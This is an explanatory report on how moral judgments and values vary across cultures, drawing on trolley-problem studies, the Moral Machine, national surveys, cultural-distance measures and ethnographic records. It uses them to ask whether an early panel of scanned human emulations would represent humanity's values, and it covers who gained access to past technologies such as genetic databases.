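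Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale doesn't fit all the Yasawan answers. The Yasawans judged a blow more leniently if it was in self-defense or necessary to fight a fire, so they were not just giving a standard reply. Later experiments in Fiji confirmed that indigenous Fijians attend more to outcomes than to intentions, though they still considered a failed attempt to do harm somewhat bad.

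Stronger support comes from evidence that doesn't involve rating scales. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues searched anthropologists' descriptions of 146 societies for *strict liability*, the rule that people must answer for harm they cause whether or not they meant it. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 clearly had such a rule, 10 had something like it and 12 did not. Three quarters of the strict liability cases concerned deaths, and the other 108 societies may differ from these 38. Still, ethnographers had described the rule in many parts of the world without looking for it, so the pattern was probably not an artifact of the experiment.

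Curtin and colleagues suggest that family structure explains part of the variation. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans can agree that he did it, but his relatives will call it an accident and the dead man's relatives will call it murder. If there are no neutral judges, a rule based only on the outcome may prevent a feud. In a society of small families and changing acquaintances, neutral judges are easier to find, and knowing a stranger's intentions helps people choose whom to trust.

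To test this, the team scored each of the ten societies on how strongly kinship organizes life, based on practices such as cousin marriage, clans and shared households. In societies where kinship mattered more, people judged deliberate and accidental hitting, theft and poisoning more alike. For hitting, nearly all of this difference between societies came from harsher judgments of accidental blows. The result is suggestive, but the study compared only ten societies, and the team registered its hypothesis after a preliminary look at the data. Among the societies in the ethnographic records, the link with kinship was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

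One of the experiments in Fiji bears on the premise that moral differences survive deliberation. Fijians gave intentions more weight after researchers prompted them to think about thoughts. Part of the difference may therefore come from which considerations people have in mind, and deliberators could bring neglected ones to each other's attention. Fijians could equally remind Californians why a community might prefer not to argue about motives. But somebody on the panel has to think of these considerations in order to raise them.

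### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The trolley problem began as a philosophers' thought experiment, but psychologists have since put it to enormous numbers of people. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues analyzed the answers of 70,000 people, given in ten languages, to three versions. In each, a runaway railroad car will kill five people unless someone acts:

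- In *Switch*, a man can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In *Loop*, the side track leads back to the five people, and the car stops only because it hits the one person there.
- In *Footbridge*, the man can stop the car by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path.

The number of deaths is the same in each dilemma. In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Footbridge it is the means of saving them, and the man has to use force against the victim. Loop is in between, because the victim's body stops the car but nobody has to push anyone.

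In all 42 countries, people were most willing to act in Switch, then in Loop, then in Footbridge. The country averages were 81, 72 and 51 percent. Awad and colleagues think such a regular order is more likely to come from basic mental processes than from local norms. The literature review in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) also cites a similar study of 45 countries with broadly consistent results, but points out that Awad's team had no direct evidence for this explanation.

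Countries differed much more in how many people accepted the sacrifice than in the order of the three scenarios from most to least accepted. The gap in acceptance between Switch and Loop looked about the same in every country with a large sample. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied by country, and the variation was clearer in larger samples. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice one person than people in the United States. But Americans were among the most willing Westerners, and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing Asians, so psychologists who compared only these countries had probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

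Comparisons of two countries can also mislead when the samples differ in age. In an experiment in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), 273 Americans and 301 Chinese rated 24 moral violations, each set in four kinds of relationship. The Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese 28. Unless researchers adjust for such a gap, they can easily mistake a difference between generations for one between cultures. Generations do differ on the Footbridge dilemma, where acceptance of the sacrifice has risen for decades and reached about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990.

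The best predictor that Awad and colleagues examined was *relational mobility*, the ease with which people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data on it, its correlation with acceptance of the sacrifice ranged from 0.56 to 0.67, depending on the case (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The link remained after the team allowed for wealth, religiosity and individualism, but it depended mostly on a handful of Asian countries.

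The proposed explanation is that people distrust someone who would sacrifice one person for five, and being distrusted does more harm where friends are hard to replace. People there might privately approve of the sacrifice but not say so, or the pressure might make it unthinkable to them. If they were only hiding their opinions, an emulated person who no longer depended on the neighbors might answer differently, but if the pressure had shaped their moral sense, they would keep that moral sense as an emulation.

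Participants came from a popular website. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73 percent were college-educated. They were also less religious and further to the left than average. None of the 42 countries is in Africa. Because the universal order was found among mostly young, educated internet users, it is weaker evidence about humanity than 70,000 answers would suggest.

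### The Moral Machine

Most visitors to that website, the Moral Machine, came to judge a different problem, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the visitor has to decide who will die. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed nearly 40 million such decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma showed two groups of one to five characters, and the car would kill one group if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved. Across the dilemmas, the software varied nine features, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were human, and whether they were crossing the street legally. This let the team estimate the weight of each feature, averaged over the others. The chance of sparing younger characters, for example, was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing older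 ones, so people saved the younger group about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones.

The team then used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based only on their nine preferences. The *Western* cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The *Eastern* cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The *Southern* cluster was mostly Latin America, together with France and some territories with French ties.

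The clusters differed most over whom to favor. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than people in the other clusters for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters gave about the same weight to protecting pedestrians over passengers and people who were obeying the law. These differences are relative to the average country, so a weak preference for the young doesn't mean that people usually saved the old.

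The preferences also varied with other differences between countries. In more individualistic countries, people put more weight on saving the larger group. In countries with more economic inequality, they treated an executive and a homeless person more unequally. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, they were less forgiving of jaywalkers. People in countries more culturally distant from the United States also tended to answer less like Americans. The correlation was 0.49, so measuring cultural distance would help an organizer find people who answer differently, but it would miss much of the variation.

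Translation doesn't explain the clusters, because the same ones appeared when the team used only answers from people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions. This answers part of Sperber's worry, but people could still have understood the task differently, and some may have treated it as a game.

Participants chose to take part, and about 70 percent were male. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable, because these are the technically minded people most likely to have thought about self-driving cars and to buy them early. But the cars also endanger pedestrians who would never buy one. A panel might be defended in the same way if the first volunteers for scanning were technology enthusiasts, and the defense would have the same flaw, because the panel's conclusions are supposed to apply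 to everybody.

The team checked whether the results would change if they reweighted the sample, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily so that its make-up matched the population's. They divided American respondents by age, sex, income and education into 300 combinations, such as young men with a degree and a high income, and weighted each combination to match census data. They dropped the twenty combinations that had no respondents. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. The strongest preferences hardly changed and stayed in the same order.

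That is reassuring for one country, but the team didn't repeat the check for the other 129. The check also works only if, within each combination, people who visit a website about self-driving cars resemble those who don't. If an older woman who plays the game has more in common with young male visitors than with other women her age, counting her answers ten times won't show what those other women think.

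Better data would not settle how to weight countries when combining their results. The published world averages give most weight to the countries that sent the most visitors, such as the United States. Giving every country equal weight would make Luxembourg count as much as China, while weighting by population would give China and India a very large influence. Awad and colleagues consider each choice both justifiable and open to criticism. Anyone setting up a panel would also have to choose how to weight countries.

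### Many Labs 2

The evidence so far suggests that culture matters a good deal, but a large replication project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), seems to point the other way. *Many Labs 2* retested 28 published findings from psychology, including results on the trolley problem. It covered 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and tested each finding in about half the samples.

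Fifteen of the findings replicated. Klein and colleagues found little difference in effect sizes between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. Effect sizes depended more on which effect they were studying than on who took part or where. If the same holds for moral judgment in general, where a panel's members come from would matter less than critics of WEIRD samples fear.

These results call for caution, partly because almost half of the effects failed to replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist in any culture can't vary much between them. The comparison of cultures was also exploratory and used only two broad groups. If Brazilians and Koreans differ from Americans in opposite directions, averaging them together can hide both differences. Participants answered in laboratories or online, so people like the Himba herders would rarely have taken part.

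An experimental effect is usually a difference between two conditions, so it can stay the same while the answers themselves change. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one country accept the sacrifice in Switch and 50 percent accept it in Footbridge, while in another country the figures are 60 and 30 percent. The effect is 30 percentage points in both countries. A psychologist studying the effect would rightly report no cultural difference in it, even though people in the second country are much less willing to accept the sacrifice in both dilemmas.

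This helps explain how the trolley results can agree with the project's. In 17 of the 19 countries where Klein and colleagues tested all three cases, people preferred acting in Switch to acting in Loop, and the two exceptions had very small samples. The preference was statistically significant in only 11 countries. Loop was significantly more acceptable than Footbridge in 16 of the 19. Many Labs 2 thus supports the claim that people everywhere rank the cases similarly, but it is much weaker evidence that they accept the sacrifice equally often.

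### Shared rankings and different weights

People in different societies seem to recognize many of the same moral considerations but to give them different weights.

| Judgment | Similar in the societies tested | Different between societies |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate and accidental wrongs | A person's reasons for acting count in some way | How far an accident excuses theft, poisoning or injury |
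| Excuses for hitting someone | Self-defense and necessity excuse it, and a sincere moral belief does not | Whether insanity or an honest mistake excuses it |
| Sacrificing one person for five | The order of Switch, Loop and Footbridge | How many people accept the sacrifice |
| Whom a car should spare | On average, humans, larger groups and the young | The weight of age, status, sex and number |

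The evidence for shared judgments is stronger for the trolley cases than for the rest, because several teams have found the same order with different samples. The evidence on excuses comes from a single experiment with few people in each society. No single comparison proves that values differ, because each has a weakness, such as translated stories or self-selected visitors. But these weaknesses differ between comparisons, so they are unlikely to all produce apparent variation where there is none.

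Societies that share moral principles can still make opposite choices if they weigh those principles differently. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. People in two countries may agree that it is better to save more lives and better to save the young, but if one country gives more weight to numbers and the other to youth, they will choose differently. A panel drawn from either country would probably list the considerations that matter in both countries, but when those considerations conflict, it would decide as its own country does.

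## Surveys and ethnographic records of what people value

Nearly everyone in the trolley and self-driving car studies had chosen to visit a website, and most were young and well educated. For a nationally representative survey, researchers select people at random from all the adults in a country, so a retired farmer is about as likely to take part as a student. They can then estimate how common an opinion is in the whole country, and ask again ten years later. But they learn less about each opinion, because an interviewer may spend only a few seconds on abortion and usually doesn't ask for reasons.

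### Moral opinions in national surveys

Researchers have run the World Values Survey in 120 countries since 1981, in rounds called waves. The seventh wave and a European sister project together reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The seventh wave closed in April 2024, after the organizers added data from India. The eighth started in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, so the latest complete figures come from the seventh.

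Participants rate how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *A growing liberalisation* (King's College London, 2023) counts answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable". The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, instead asked more than 30,000 adults in 2025 whether each of nine behaviors was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, 2026).

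The table gives the percentage who called homosexuality and divorce justifiable in the World Values Survey (WVS, 2017–2019) and the percentage who called them unacceptable in Pew's survey.

| Country | Homosexuality justifiable (WVS) | Homosexuality unacceptable (Pew) | Divorce justifiable (WVS) | Divorce unacceptable (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2 | 96 | 5 | 55 |
| Indonesia | 2 | 93 | 7 | 45 |
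| India | – | 59 | – | 65 |
| China | 7 | – | 14 | – |
| South Korea | 3 | 56 | 11 | 12 |
| Brazil | 26 | 28 | 41 | 21 |
| Japan | 44 | 21 | 42 | 7 |
| United States | 44 | 39 | 38 | 23 |
| Germany | 67 | 5 | 57 | 5 |
| Sweden | 81 | 5 | 79 | 4 |

Nigeria and Sweden are almost as far apart on homosexuality as two countries can be, but the divide is not simply between the West and everyone else. Japanese people were as likely as Americans to call homosexuality justifiable, and only about half as likely to call it unacceptable. Western countries also differ among themselves. According to King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023), 30 percent of Americans consider the death penalty justifiable, compared with 7 percent of Germans.

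Americans were in the middle of the range on most of the behaviors in Pew's survey. Ninety percent condemned extramarital affairs, about as many as in Indonesia, but only 29 percent condemned gambling, one of the lowest figures. An American panel would therefore not always hold extreme views, though a Swedish one would be at or near the end of the range on abortion, divorce and homosexuality.

The two surveys also show how much people's answers depend on the question. In the World Values Survey, only 11 percent of South Koreans called divorce justifiable, but in Pew's survey only 12 percent called it unacceptable. Opinion may have changed in the roughly eight years between the surveys, but most South Koreans probably hold a view in between. In the World Values Survey they could choose the middle of the scale, and in Pew's they could say that divorce wasn't a moral issue.

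The West differs more clearly from the rest of the world on religion. The World Values Survey asks people how important God is in their lives, again from 1 to 10. In the unweighted American data for 2017 in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 39 percent of participants chose 10 and 16 percent chose 1. Religion Unplugged's *What The World Values Survey Reveals About Global Belief In God* reports that in the seventh wave, at least 90 percent of people believed in God in 31 of the 54 countries with data. Religion Unplugged's *Examining The Countries That Are The Most (And Least) Religious* (2023) lists several countries, none of them in the West, where at least 95 percent of people call religion very important, including Indonesia, Egypt and Jordan. If the first people to be scanned resembled the visitors to the Moral Machine website, who were less religious than average, the panel would have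 far too few members who think God's will settles moral questions.

### Cultural distance

An organizer who wanted panel members with different values could compare countries question by question, but there are hundreds of questions and thousands of pairs of countries. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, reduced the comparison to a single number, the cultural distance between two populations. They borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to measure how far two populations differ in their genes, and applied it to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. The calculation has five steps:

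1. Choose questions about values, beliefs and behavior, leaving out facts such as age and sex.
2. Group the answers to each question into at most four types. "Very important" and "rather important" become one type, for example, and "not very important" and "not at all important" become another.
3. For each question, find how often two people from the same country give different answers, and how often two people from the combined population of both countries do.
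4. Subtract the first rate from the second, and divide the result by the second.
5. Average the results over all the questions.

Suppose two equally large countries answer a yes-or-no question about divorce. Two thirds of people say yes in one country, and one third in the other. Within either country, the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.444. In the combined population, half say yes, so the probability is 0.5. The distance between the countries is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the same share of people said yes in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no.

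Muthukrishna and colleagues published distances from the United States and, for comparison, from China:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
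| China | 0.150 | – |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 0.167 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Surprisingly, Singapore is culturally closer to the United States than Great Britain is, so an American panel that recruited Singaporeans to include Asia would gain little variety, and less than if it recruited Swedes. Two countries at similar distances from the United States may also be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are both moderately distant from it, at 0.115 and 0.102, but they are 0.261 from each other, which is farther than any country in the data is from the United States.

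The method compares all the answers in each country, so it detects differences that averages miss. On a well-known scale of individualism, Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, although Brazilians vary more than Turks in their beliefs and values overall. Muthukrishna and colleagues also measured the average distance between regions within large populations, which was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Two regions of India are typically about as far apart culturally as the United States and Japan, so one or two Indian members could hardly speak for the country.

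The number is a limited guide to recruitment. It covers politics, work and family life as well as morality, and weights a question about the purpose of a job the same as one about abortion. Grouping the answers prevents a national habit of choosing extreme answers from looking like a difference in values, but it also hides real differences between mild and strong opinions. The scale also isn't proportional, so a distance of 0.2 isn't twice as large a difference as 0.1.

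### Variation between and within countries

Cultural distance can also be read as the share of the total variation in two countries' answers that lies between the countries rather than within them. Even for the United States and Egypt, that share is less than a quarter on average, so most of the disagreement is among people in the same country.

Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz reached a similar conclusion in 2011, after comparing data on values from dozens of countries. They argued that values vary much more within countries than between them, and that researchers should not assume that members of a nation share the same values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews this debate and contrasts their position with that of Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units, with a stronger influence than demographic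 differences within a country or a religion shared across borders.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different comparisons. Two Nigerians may disagree about a great deal while the average Nigerian Christian still has more in common with the average Nigerian Muslim than with the average Swedish Christian. Pew's figures on abortion are consistent with this. Majorities of Christians in the African countries surveyed consider it wrong, but only 7 percent of Christians in Sweden do. Among Muslims, 93 percent in Indonesia and about a third in Israel consider it wrong. Most people without a religion in Brazil and South Africa also call abortion wrong, but in Europe only about one in ten or fewer do.

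The Global Preference Survey also found that attitudes economists study vary substantially between countries, and even more within them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the survey as proof of the variation between countries. The economist Armin Falk and colleagues, who published it in 2018, questioned 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism, and readiness to return favors and punish unfairness. They had chosen the questions by checking which answers best predicted how German students behaved in experiments with real money. Patience would matter directly on a panel, whose members might have to weigh people alive now against people in the distant future. Organizers could find both patient and impatient people in their own country, though perhaps not in the same proportions as in the rest of the world.

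Those proportions can decide the outcome even when the share of variation between countries is small. In the divorce example, only 11 percent of the variation lies between the two countries, yet a vote would go two to one in favor in the first and two to one against in the second. The share also depends heavily on the question, so an average over many values is a poor guide to any single question a panel votes on. For Nigeria and Sweden, the same formula applied to Pew's figures gives 0.83 on whether homosexuality is unacceptable and less than 0.01 on extramarital affairs.

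### Education, class, religion and age

Some of the variation within countries follows traits, such as education, by which early scanning would probably select people. In Pew's survey, people with less education were more likely to disapprove of nearly every behavior. Seventy percent of Mexicans who had not finished secondary school called marijuana use wrong, compared with 39 percent of those who had. That 31-point gap is almost as large as the 33-point gap between Mexico (56 percent) and the United States (23 percent). A panel of graduates would therefore probably be too permissive.

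Moral views also differ within countries by income, denomination and sex. In an earlier Pew survey of 34 countries, people with higher incomes were generally less likely to say that one must believe in God to be moral. The gap was widest in the United States, at 24 points, Christianity Today reported. Protestants and Catholics in the same country usually agree on moral questions, but 59 percent of American Protestants call homosexuality wrong, compared with 34 percent of American Catholics. In Greece, 40 percent of men call it wrong, compared with 20 percent of women.

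Young adults are more permissive than their elders about marijuana, pornography, alcohol, gambling and homosexuality. They are somewhat stricter about affairs, which 85 percent of Canadians under 40 and 73 percent of older Canadians call wrong. So a panel of young people would not give more liberal answers to every question.

Wightman and colleagues have evidence that balancing the panel on such characteristics alone, or on nationality alone, would not be enough, at least in Europe. They compared the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel with those of ten language models, and tried to predict how closely each person's answers matched the models'. A person's country alone predicted this about as well as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and personal characteristics together predicted it much better than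 either did alone.

### Values that most societies share

Researchers have found strong similarities in what people in different countries value. Schwartz had identified ten broad values that people in many cultures recognize, among them *benevolence* (care for people close to oneself), *universalism* (concern for all people and for nature), *self-direction* (independent thought and action) and *power* (status and control over others). In 2001 he and Anat Bardi compared how groups in different countries ranked the ten. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, as well as schoolteachers from 56 nations and college students from 54.

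The rankings were very similar. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism were consistently at the top, and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom, with security, conformity, achievement and hedonism in between. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.8 or higher with the cross-cultural average. Teachers and students are better educated than most people, so the evidence is weaker for the many countries where only they were sampled. But the pattern also appeared in the 13 broader samples. A panel from almost any of these countries would probably agree that caring for others matters more than having power over them.

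Ethnographic records reach people whom survey teams rarely interview. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues used them in 2019 to test the theory that morality consists of rules for cooperation. From the theory they derived seven kinds of behavior that people everywhere should consider good:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favors
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
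- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

They then searched the records of 60 societies for passages on these behaviors and noted whether people judged them good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases the judgment was positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where stealing openly from others could win admiration because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of them.

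Curry, Mark Alfano and Marc Cheong later extended the search to 256 societies. They had a computer count words associated with each of the seven behaviors, and checked its results against the earlier hand coding. They again found signs of most of the seven in most societies and in every region, and the results differed little by region or by how a society made its living. A word count is a cruder test than hand coding, since it can show that ethnographers wrote about bravery in a moral context but not what the people they studied thought of it.

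These are good reasons to doubt that a narrow panel would overlook a basic value that the rest of humanity holds. They don't rule it out, because Curry's team looked only for behaviors their theory predicted. A society might care deeply about something that has little to do with cooperation, such as the purity of food.

Psychologists who study moral foundations, the basic concerns behind moral judgments, have had to revise their list after working in more countries. The original questionnaire covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Using data from 25 populations, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that fairness combined two concerns, *equality* (everyone should get the same) and *proportionality* (people should get what they have earned). Their second version of the questionnaire, published in 2023, measured the resulting six foundations reliably across these populations,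 but how the foundations related to one another, and which was most central, varied by culture.

Atari had earlier led a study in Iran that found a concern missing from the original five. Iranians call it *qeirat*, which roughly means honor. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it did not emerge as a separate concern in the WEIRD sample even when the researchers looked for it. Deliberators from WEIRD societies who started from the standard list of five foundations might never have discussed it.

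### From shared values to particular acts

People who share a general value can still disagree about what serves it. Two people may both think that family is extremely important, but one may oppose divorce because it breaks up families while the other accepts it because it gets children out of unhappy homes. More information about how divorce affects children might help them agree.

Values can also conflict. In the car dilemmas, for example, saving more lives can conflict with saving the young. People in the ethnographic records approve of both helping relatives and dividing things fairly, but the studies by Curry and colleagues don't measure which takes priority when an official has to choose between a cousin and a better-qualified stranger. They also leave open who counts as part of the group one should help. A warrior who raids another village may be brave and loyal to his own group, but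 the people he raids will judge him differently.

People in two countries can rank values in the same order and still disagree about particular cases. Suppose self-direction and conformity average 5.0 and 3.0 on a six-point scale in one country, and 4.4 and 4.2 in the other. If a woman wants to leave her husband against her family's wishes, nearly everyone in the first country may support her, while people in the second may be almost evenly split. Schwartz and Bardi's correlations would show little difference between the two countries.

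*Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) supports this explanation by linking people's opinions of divorce to their broader values. People considered divorce more justifiable in countries that emphasize autonomy than in those that emphasize embeddedness, meaning a person's ties to the group. Within countries, people accepted divorce more if they cared more about self-direction, stimulation and pleasure, and less if they cared more about tradition and conformity. Personal values made more difference in countries that emphasize autonomy.

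Some acts do attract wide agreement. In each of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, at least half of adults called extramarital affairs unacceptable, and in nearly all of them, two thirds or more either accepted contraception or didn't regard it as a moral issue. A panel could probably settle such questions in a way that most of the world would accept. Harder questions, such as abortion, tend to involve conflicts between widely held values, and a panel deciding what to do with the resources of other star systems would face conflicts that no survey has asked about.

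### Change over time

Opinions can change quickly. In 1981, 12 percent of people in Britain considered homosexuality justifiable, and by 2022 it was 66 percent. Younger people replacing older ones can't explain all of the change, because among those born before the end of the Second World War the figure rose from 7 to 44 percent. Other moral opinions hardly changed. For example, almost nobody approved of taking bribes in either year.

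If researchers had scanned a British panel in 1981, its members would have begun deliberating with roughly the view of homosexuality that people in China or the Philippines reported in the late 2010s. This counts against treating a country's moral opinions as fixed. It is less clear what it shows about deliberation, because people changed their minds while laws, churches, television and their own families were also changing.

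Many countries have moved in the same direction. In half of the 22 countries that Evans and colleagues compared with Pew's 2013 survey, a smaller share of people called divorce wrong than in 2013. The share fell from 59 to 30 percent in Kenya but rose from 53 to 65 percent in India. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a similar trend for everyday behavior, based on 25,422 people in 90 societies.

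Even so, countries have not grown more alike on the whole. Among 76 countries with repeated World Values Survey data between 1981 and 2022, national averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions. The spread of opinion on homosexuality more than doubled. When the survey first covered Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest data, the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan.

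The largest gap opened between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, over tolerance and personal freedom. Countries in the same region became more similar. Wealth alone doesn't explain the divergence, since Hong Kong and Canada both roughly doubled their income per person after 2000 while their views on homosexuality moved further apart. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier decades, and it has slowed since. Still, a panel recruited only from rich Western countries today would be less typical of humanity on these questions than one recruited in the 1980s.

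### What surveys and ethnographies miss

Sperber's doubt about whether people in different societies were answering the same question applies to surveys too. Pew interviewed Americans only in English and Spanish, which excluded people who speak neither well. It also used slightly different wording for Americans, asking them whether acts were "morally wrong" and everyone else whether they were "morally unacceptable". Statisticians can check whether a set of questions measures the same attitude in each country. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods, which found that the World Values Survey's broad value scales failed such tests outside the most advanced democracies. The questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory did better in tests with European data. Single questions about divorce or homosexuality involve less interpretation than a scale that combines many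 answers, but the problem still applies to them.

Surveys also force people to choose from a few answers. Someone who thinks abortion is acceptable early in pregnancy and wrong later has no good option. Pew's interviewers recorded "it depends" only if people volunteered it. In Nigeria and Indonesia they asked the questions face to face, whereas most Americans answered alone online. Homosexuality is a crime in Nigeria, so some Nigerians may have hesitated to tell a stranger that they saw nothing wrong with it. Such caution could exaggerate the gap with Sweden, though it is unlikely to account for all 91 points.

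Many people don't answer surveys. In Pew's main American survey, 89 percent of invited panel members responded, but the response rate was only about 3 percent counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Researchers reweight the answers by age, education, religion and other characteristics, but this correction has the same weakness as in the Moral Machine study. Both Pew and the World Values Survey leave out children and most people in prisons and other institutions. National samples also include very few people from small indigenous groups, so the opinions of people like the Hadza or the Himba hardly affect the results.

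For those groups, ethnographic records are often the best evidence available. But many are decades old, and most come from outsiders who relied on whichever members of the community were willing to talk to them.

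## Who gained access to earlier technologies, and who could be scanned first

A panel could still reflect the world's differences in values if its organizers could scan people from everywhere. Genetic research, medical imaging and large health databases are the best guides to whether that would be possible, because they also depend on expensive equipment and trained staff in particular places.

An *access filter* is any condition of cost, place, law or health that limits who can be scanned. Access is separate from willingness, so these filters would narrow a panel even if everyone were eager to join. A devout woman in a village without a clinic might refuse a scan on religious grounds, but she also couldn't get one if she wanted it. Records of past technologies seldom distinguish between the two. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of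 the narrowness of genetic research to mistrust after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated.

### Genetic studies and health databases

Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing the DNA of thousands of people with and without it. By a 2009 count, 96 percent of these studies had used mainly people of European ancestry, who are roughly 17 percent of the world's population. Yet this ought to be one of the easiest kinds of research to spread around the world, because a volunteer usually gives only a little blood or saliva and pays nothing.

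By 2016, people of non-European ancestry made up 19 percent of participants, mostly because of new studies in Asia, but by 2021 their share had dropped to 14 percent. An online tally by Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science put the European share at 89 percent in March 2020 and later at almost 96 percent. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) gives 90.5 percent for mid-2025.

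These figures partly reflect repeat counting, because the tally includes a person once for every study that uses their data. In 2021 it reached almost 3.7 billion participants in the United Kingdom, a country of 67 million. Many were repeat counts of volunteers in UK Biobank, a database that links the DNA and health records of about half a million people. About 30 percent of studies in the GWAS Catalog, a public register of this research, use UK Biobank, and 70 percent of those analyze only the samples labelled European.

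Genetic research looks more diverse when we count studies instead of participants. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* reports that people of non-European background made up more than a tenth of the participants in 23 percent of studies before 2017, and in 35 percent by the end of 2024. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* reports that the median number of ancestry groups per study in genetic research on heart disease and stroke has nearly tripled in four years. Geneticists have sampled a wider range of people, but they keep reusing data from a narrow group.

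Where people lived affected whose DNA researchers read more than cost did. Taking part cost volunteers almost nothing, so cost to them can't have determined who was included. Reading DNA also became far cheaper for researchers, without a matching change in whose DNA they read. Corpas and colleagues cite an estimate that 72 percent of participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. In Iceland, which has only about 400,000 inhabitants, the company deCODE Genetics built a large database of their DNA. Cheaper technology was most useful to institutions that already had samples, health records and staff.

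UK Biobank's participants are also older than the British population. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* reports that their average age is 57 and 54 percent are women, and places 84 percent of them in its European group. Corpas and colleagues point out that researchers regularly leave the database's roughly 35,000 people labelled non-European out of their analyses. Similarly, if running emulations cost more than scanning people, a project assembling a panel might hold scans from fifty countries but run only the people whose language its staff spoke.

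Ancestry is a rough guide to culture, so ancestry figures can make a sample look culturally broader than it is. A Black participant from Atlanta, for example, may count as having African ancestry but has grown up in American society. In 2023, 0.47 percent of participants were labelled "African", a group that excludes African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans.

The narrow data have already led to worse results for the people left out. Navoly's *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* reports that genetic risk scores developed from European data can be up to 4.9 times less accurate in other populations. But risk scores are easier to check than a panel's conclusions, because doctors can compare the predictions with who falls ill.

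Clinical trials may be a closer parallel to early scanning, which would be an experimental procedure under medical supervision. From 2015 to 2019, 76 percent of participants in trials reported by the US Food and Drug Administration were mainly of European descent, 11 percent were Asian and 7 percent were African or African American. Exceptions included trials for sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, where African and African American participants outnumbered other groups. Corpas and colleagues think this happened because researchers went to the communities with the most patients.

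### MRI scanners

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet to make pictures of the inside of the body, including the brain. Hospitals have had it for about 40 years, long enough to see how widely an expensive scanner spreads.

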